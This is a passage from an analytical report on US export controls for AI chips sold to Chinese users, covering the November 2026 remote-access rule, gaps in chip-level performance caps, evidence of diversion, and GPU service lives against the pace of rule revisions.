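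The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have wanted the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that the Commerce Department had resisted publication "to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed for months.

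### Which chips count towards the total

The licence requirement covers chips in 3A090, computers containing them and some related products. It includes the lower tier of 3A090, which covers chips that exporters could once send to China after notifying BIS. The requirement does not apply to chips outside 3A090, however many a data centre has.

The H20 is not a covered chip, because its TPP of 2,368 and its low performance density put it just below the 2023 thresholds. Nvidia needed a licence to send H20s to China from April 2025 only because the government had sent it a letter requiring one. A data centre in Malaysia could have 10,000 H20s and rent them all to Chinese companies. Their combined TPP would be 23.7 million, almost twice the limit, but none of it would count because the chips are not covered. They would also have about eleven times the total memory bandwidth of 757 H200s, which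 would make them much better at generating text for many users. The cap that Nvidia set in 2023 for sales to China therefore also keeps the H20 outside the limit on data centres in other countries, a use nobody had in mind when Nvidia designed the chip.

Gaming cards such as the RTX 4090D are outside 3A090 too, but they are poorly suited to large models because they have less memory and no NVLink.

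It is less clear whether H20s count towards the limit in a data centre that also has H200s. TechPowerUp describes aggregate TPP as the sum over every accelerator in the facility, which would include H20s, while Morrison Foerster lists only the covered products. An operator with 5,000 H20s serving Chinese companies could add ten H200s before needing a licence if the H20s count, or 757 if they do not.

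The rule may also affect capped chips already in China. It applies to data centres "wherever located", so on a plain reading a Chinese cloud company that rents out 2,404 A800s, all bought legally in 2023, is over the limit. BIS could hardly inspect such a data centre, and the threat of future export restrictions means little to a company that already cannot buy most American chips. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments could be challenged.

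### Why a limit on each chip cannot enforce a total

The computing power of a data centre is the number of chips multiplied by the TPP of each, and fuses fix only the TPP. If Nvidia disabled half of every H200, an operator could still reach a total of 12 million with 1,516 chips instead of 758, which would take more electricity and floor space. The performance density test does not prevent this, because a chip that passes it can go into a data centre of any size.

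A chip also has no information about who is renting it. An operator with 5,000 H200s needs no licence under the new section if it lets Chinese companies use 700 and rents the rest to a Malaysian bank. If it moves another 100 from the bank to a Chinese customer, it needs a licence, although the hardware is the same. Designs that restrict how many chips can exchange data at full speed, like the "fixed set", could limit every group to 757 H200s. But they would also slow the bank's large jobs, and the operator could still rent several groups to Chinese companies.

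Counting by data centre also leaves a gap, because the threshold applies to the supplier rather than the customer. Ten Chinese companies that use the same data centre have to share its 12 million TPP, but one company could rent 757 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators and have 7,570. The rule adds data centres together only if they are "linked", which Morrison Foerster explains as sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data as a unified whole. A customer that trained one model across all ten sites, exchanging results every few hundred steps, might be linking them in that sense, possibly without the operators knowing. The firm suggests that companies comment on how BIS adds up separate sites.

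Another gap, according to Nanos and colleagues, is that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

The rule therefore depends heavily on suppliers knowing their customers. BIS also now requires a licence for exports to five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), whatever the size of the data centre, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the supplier files reports. A week later, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had been told to suspend shipments to the four Asian countries. According to Nanos and colleagues, data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

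Trade statistics give some support to the concern about diversion. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips, far more than the H200s that arrived legally. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of that difference could have legitimate causes, since China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the category includes ordinary servers. Prices are stronger evidence of smuggling. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips. Smuggled chips of that kind would have no export cap, since their makers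 built them for other markets.

### The end of the Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and it never did, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. It included country quotas and controls on the parameters of trained models, and lawyers could not be sure which parts still mattered.

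Some confusion came from a requirement that predated the Diffusion Rule. Since November 2023, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies have needed licences for advanced chips. Guidance issued in May by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved part of this requirement into a new worldwide one. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, that part was left in a rule that was formally in force but not enforced. The later November rule restored the earlier country-based requirements and removed the worldwide one.

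The new limit is lower than the old quotas but applies more narrowly. The November threshold is 45% of the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in the middle group of countries import each year without a licence. That quota would have applied to everything the buyer imported, whoever used it, while the November limit counts only what a data centre provides to companies from China and the other listed countries. An operator with no such customers can therefore grow as large as it likes, unless it is in one of the countries for which the chips themselves need a licence.

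### Thresholds written into statute

BIS made each of these changes without asking Congress, and several bills would limit its power to do so. The SAFE Chips Act, which Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced in December 2025, would have required the Commerce Department to refuse licences for 30 months for any chip more advanced than those China could then buy. If Congress had passed it at once, the department could not have licensed H200 exports to China, as the January rule allows, until mid-2028.

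The AI Overwatch Act, part of the defence bill that Congress was close to passing in December 2026, would set its limit higher, at Blackwell's level, for at least 18 months. The immediate effect would be small, since the B200 is well above the January thresholds and BIS therefore already presumes that it will deny licences for such chips. But the Act would stop BIS from raising its thresholds to Blackwell's level during that time, as it had raised them to the H200's. Nanos and colleagues also expect progress on RASA, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over rented computing power and so make the November rule harder to challenge in court.

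Congress has written a performance threshold into export law before, in a 1997 law that briefly applied to Apple's G4. That law required a six-month wait before any increase in the threshold. A similar wait would matter more for AI chips, because the best ones improve faster than desktop computers did and a chipmaker may have to commit to a design years ahead.

These bills would give little protection to a chipmaker that wanted to build a fixed performance cap into its chips. They would stop the government from loosening its export limits, but BIS could still tighten them at any time, by rule or by letter. Nvidia lost the Chinese market for the A800 and the H20 when the government tightened its limits, and a statutory ceiling at Blackwell's level would not have prevented either loss.

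## How long capped chips stay in service and how many rules they outlast

The A800, the oldest of Nvidia's capped chips, reached Chinese customers in November 2022, so the first ones are now four years old. How many more rule changes they will outlast depends on their service life, the time from first use to retirement. Investors have argued about the service life of AI chips since late 2025, because a difference of a year or two changes the reported profits of the largest technology companies by billions of dollars.

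### Accounting lives

A company that buys servers pays for them at once but spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use them. A billion dollars' worth of servers costs $200 million a year over five years, or $167 million over six, so a longer expected life raises profits at first. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, collected the server lifespans that five large buyers use in their accounts. Their annual reports do not list AI chips separately from other servers. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* gives the date of Microsoft's change.

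| Company | Accounting life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some | Cut some from six to five, January 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Extended most to 5.5, January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None in its 2025 report |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Extended from four to six, July 2022 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Extended from five to six, January 2023 |

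Microsoft announced another extension in July 2026, from 15 years to 25, but CFO Dive reports that it applies to data centre and office buildings.

Amazon shortened its estimate of how long some of its equipment would stay in service on the same day that Meta lengthened its own. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attributes the cut to "the increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. The change lowered Amazon's 2025 profit by $1.0 billion, while Meta's raised its profit by $2.59 billion, according to Hudson Labs. Amazon had also decided in late 2024 to retire some equipment early, which cost about $920 million in one quarter. The investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet concludes that an estimate of six years had been too long.

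Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is less sure. Accounting rules define useful life as how long a particular company expects to use its equipment, so two companies with different replacement plans can both be right to report different useful lives. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years also subtracts the expected resale price from the cost before spreading it over those years, which narrows the difference in annual depreciation.

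These figures therefore reflect what American companies expect to do. They are weak evidence of when a chip stops working or what Chinese owners of capped chips will do.

### Failure rates

Few AI chips break. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from Delta, a cluster at the American supercomputing centre NCSA, which ran 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. The centre had to replace six cards in all, equivalent to 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. At the higher rate, 96% of the chips would still work after five years, but that rate is very rough because it rests on only two replacements.

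Meta's training of its Llama 3 model gives a much higher figure, 9% a year. Faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. Zeoli points out that Meta counted interruptions, and that most memory errors need a restart rather than a new card.

Neither cluster had run its chips for five years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US ran 27,756 V100s for five and a half years at over 80% utilisation, and only 0.4% of them had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip cannot correct. This is the best evidence here that heavy use does not wear chips out within their usual accounting life.

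### Old chips on the rental market

Cloud companies have kept chips in service for longer than the lifespans they use in their accounts. Microsoft withdrew the V100 from its cloud service in September 2025, after eight years, and Google withdrew its last P100s, an older Nvidia chip, in September 2026, after nine. According to Zeoli, chip failure was not the reason in either case.

The A100 dates from 2020 and is still in demand. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for one that year, and by September 2026 the price was between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Running an A100 costs its owner about $0.40 an hour, mostly for space in a data centre. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in August that it had signed an A100 contract lasting into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

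An owner has a reason to keep a chip as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Starting from $1.30 an hour and falling 18% a year, the A100's rent would reach $0.40 in about six years. A cap reduces the work a chip does in an hour and so, presumably, what a customer will pay. That brings the retirement date forward:

years lost = log(slowdown) ÷ log(1 ÷ 0.82)

In the earlier training example, a step took 5% longer on the A800 than on the A100, and 24% longer on the H800 than on the H100. If rents for both capped chips fell at the A100's rate, the A800 would leave service about three months early and the H800 about 13 months early. Neither loss is large enough to remove capped chips from service before the rules change again.

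Chinese owners probably keep their chips longer than this, because they cannot freely buy faster ones. Reselling is also difficult, since BIS requires authorisation for transfers of controlled chips within China. However, pressure from Beijing to use Chinese chips gives owners a reason to replace foreign ones sooner.

Software support may limit how long capped chips stay in service. In August 2025 Nvidia released a version of CUDA, the software used to program its chips, that dropped support for the V100's generation, which had appeared eight years earlier. On the same schedule, support would end in about 2028 for the A800 and about 2030 for the H800 and H20. The H20 is based on the H100 but entered mass production two years later, so its first buyers would get about six years of new software rather than eight. They could keep using old versions after that, but are unlikely to do so for the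 two decades that some weak phone and radio ciphers stayed in use.

### Whether useful life is nearer three years or six

The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that the large technology companies were assuming too long a useful life for their AI hardware. He puts it at two to three years, which is how often he believes companies replace the hardware, according to the National Law Review. He estimated that the technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia now releases a new chip design roughly every year, and each one lowers what customers will pay for the old ones.

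Fortune (2026) reports a related argument from Brightman, another critic of the longer lives. Brightman considers an asset obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. This test is much stricter than the one an owner applies when deciding whether to switch a chip off, because by then the purchase price has already been spent and only the running costs matter.

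The date of purchase matters so much because rents for the H100 have fallen. An hour cost more than $8 in the summer of 2023 and $1.70 on one-year contracts in October 2025. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so it paid for itself in about 17 months. At $1.70 an hour, with the same use and purchase price, it would earn about $8,000 a year and take five years to pay for itself.

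Rents then rose again, with one-year contracts for the H100 reaching $2.35 by March 2026. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, had already said in late 2025 that when a contract for a batch of H100s expired, the company immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, answered Burry by saying that A100s sold six years earlier were still fully utilised. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has said that the company's own AI chips are also fully utilised at seven and eight years old, which undercuts a widely repeated lifespan estimate of one to three years from an unnamed Alphabet architect.

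Software may also explain the demand. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a company that sells data on chip rents, argues that demand for openly available models supports older chips because customers can run these models cheaply on rented hardware.

Nvidia and CoreWeave both gain if investors believe that chips last, and rents could fall again when supply catches up. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, also warns that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough. But a cap slows a chip for as long as it runs, whether or not buying it was wise. As an estimate of how long chips run, six years is much better supported than three, and eight or nine is possible.

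### Three caps under five rules

The next table compares the A800, H800 and H20 with each version of the rules. The first answer in each cell is whether the rule still treated the chip more leniently than it would have treated an uncapped version. The second is whether the cap still slowed the user.

| Rule | A800 (capped links) | H800 (capped links) | H20 (capped arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Not yet on sale |
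| October 2023 | No / Yes | No / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| April 2025 | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| January 2026 | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| November 2026 | No / Yes | No / Yes | Yes, by accident / Yes |

The cap slowed the chip's user in all 14 cells but served a purpose under the rule in four. One of those four is an accidental advantage for the H20, which does not count towards the limit on computing power for Chinese companies when it is used in data centres outside China.

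The A800 and H800 already needed licences before the April 2025 requirement, and their memory bandwidth alone would have exceeded its reported limits, however slow their links. Without its cap, the H20 would be roughly an H100 with larger and faster memory, and it would fall within both of the January 2026 limits.

The second answer is always yes because each cap still slowed some work, most of all training large models, though no cap slowed a single chip generating text for one user.

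More generously, a cap could be said to have "served" for as long as it helped the US government slow AI development in China. By that standard, the caps on the A800 and H800 served until January 2026, because BIS still wanted to hold back the training of large models there. BIS then became willing to consider licences for H100s and H200s with full-speed links. After that, it is hard to name any American aim that depends on keeping an H800's links slow.

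### Revisions within a five-year life

To count how many revisions a chip outlasts, we define a revision as any US action that took effect and changed the thresholds or metrics that determine how the government treats AI chips meant for Chinese users. There have been four since the October 2022 rule, in October 2023, April 2025, January 2026 and November 2026. We include the April 2025 change, even though it was made by letter, because it added memory and link speeds as criteria.

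That definition leaves out the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, its abandonment in May 2025, and the December 2024 control on memory sold separately. It also leaves out the summer 2025 decision to start granting licences for the H20, because the licence requirement stayed the same. Adding those four events would double the count to eight. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule also narrowed the ways a chip factory can show that a customer's design is not a restricted one, but that change is part of a revision already counted.

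| Chip | Assumed start of service | End of five years | Revisions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | November 2027 | 4 |
| H800 | Spring 2023 | Spring 2028 | 4 |
| H20 | Mid-2024 | Mid-2029 | 3 |

The four revisions came over 49 months, about one a year. If that pace continues, there will be about five revisions during a chip's five-year life. The comment period on the November rule closes on 19 January 2027. The first A800s will then have ten months left of their five years, so BIS could revise the rule again within that time.

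A chip with a shorter service life would outlast fewer revisions of the export rules. But an A800 that entered service in November 2022 and retired after three years would still have outlasted two, including the one that ended the legal advantage of its cap.

Three of the four revisions tightened the controls and one loosened them. Morrison Foerster describes the trend since 2022 as a progressive expansion, "albeit in fits and starts". A chipmaker setting a permanent cap in 2022 could perhaps have guessed the general direction, but choosing a cap that would last also meant guessing which quantities BIS would measure next, and those changed with every revision.

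### How quickly one year's chips shrink as a share

None of this would matter much if capped chips soon became a negligible part of the world's computing power. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose that sales grew at this rate in the past and continue to do so, and that nobody retires a chip. The chips sold in any one year then make up 60% of the total at the end of that year, and their share after *n* more years is:

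share = 0.6 × 0.4<sup>*n*</sup>

Epoch AI saw some signs that growth was slowing, although they were not statistically significant, so the table also shows a much slower rate of 1.5-fold a year.

| Years later | Growth of 2.5× a year | Growth of 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 33% |
| 1 | 24% | 22% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 4.4% |

At Epoch AI's rate, one year's chips fall below a tenth of the total within two years and below a hundredth within five. Retiring old chips would barely change this, because chips more than five years old would make up only about 1% of the total anyway. Sales figures fit this pattern. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the new B300 brought in more than half.

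This is a good argument that old caps reduce the world's total computing power very little. It is weaker for a particular owner. A company that could buy nothing after its H800s would still do all its work on them five years later, however many chips other companies had bought. The share also doesn't measure what the chips can do. At the middling rate of algorithmic progress used earlier, each H800 could by then do work that would have taken 180 of them five years before, which matters to a government trying to prevent one specific use.

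### H800s and H20s in China

Public figures on capped chips in China cover orders and sales rather than the number still running, but they are enough to estimate a rough upper limit for the H20. The Institute for Progress expected the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had ordered by early 2025 to more than double the number in the country, so fewer than 1.3 million were already there. Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the licence requirement took effect, or about 370,000 chips at the orders' price of about $12,300 each. Later deliveries were small, so China has at most about 1.7 million H20s, even if none has failed.

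That many H20s can do about as much arithmetic as 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI put the world total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, so all the H20s in China made up less than 2% of it. They have about as much memory bandwidth as two million H100s, and bandwidth matters more for generating text. The cap therefore makes them a small part of the world's training capacity, but they are still a sizeable part of its capacity for answering users.

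Much less is public about the H800. DeepSeek disclosed 2,048 of them, but one company's cluster is no basis for a national total.

Smuggling has probably made both chips less important within China. SemiAnalysis's estimate implies 750,000 to a million restricted chips. If each is about as fast as an H100, together they do three to four times as much arithmetic as all the H20s.

The November 2026 rule may make the older chips more valuable again. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers may now train their models at home and use data centres abroad for inference, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of its research. H20s are poor at training, so developers who cannot get smuggled chips or H200s would have more training work for their A800s and H800s, although those chips' slow links hold back training.
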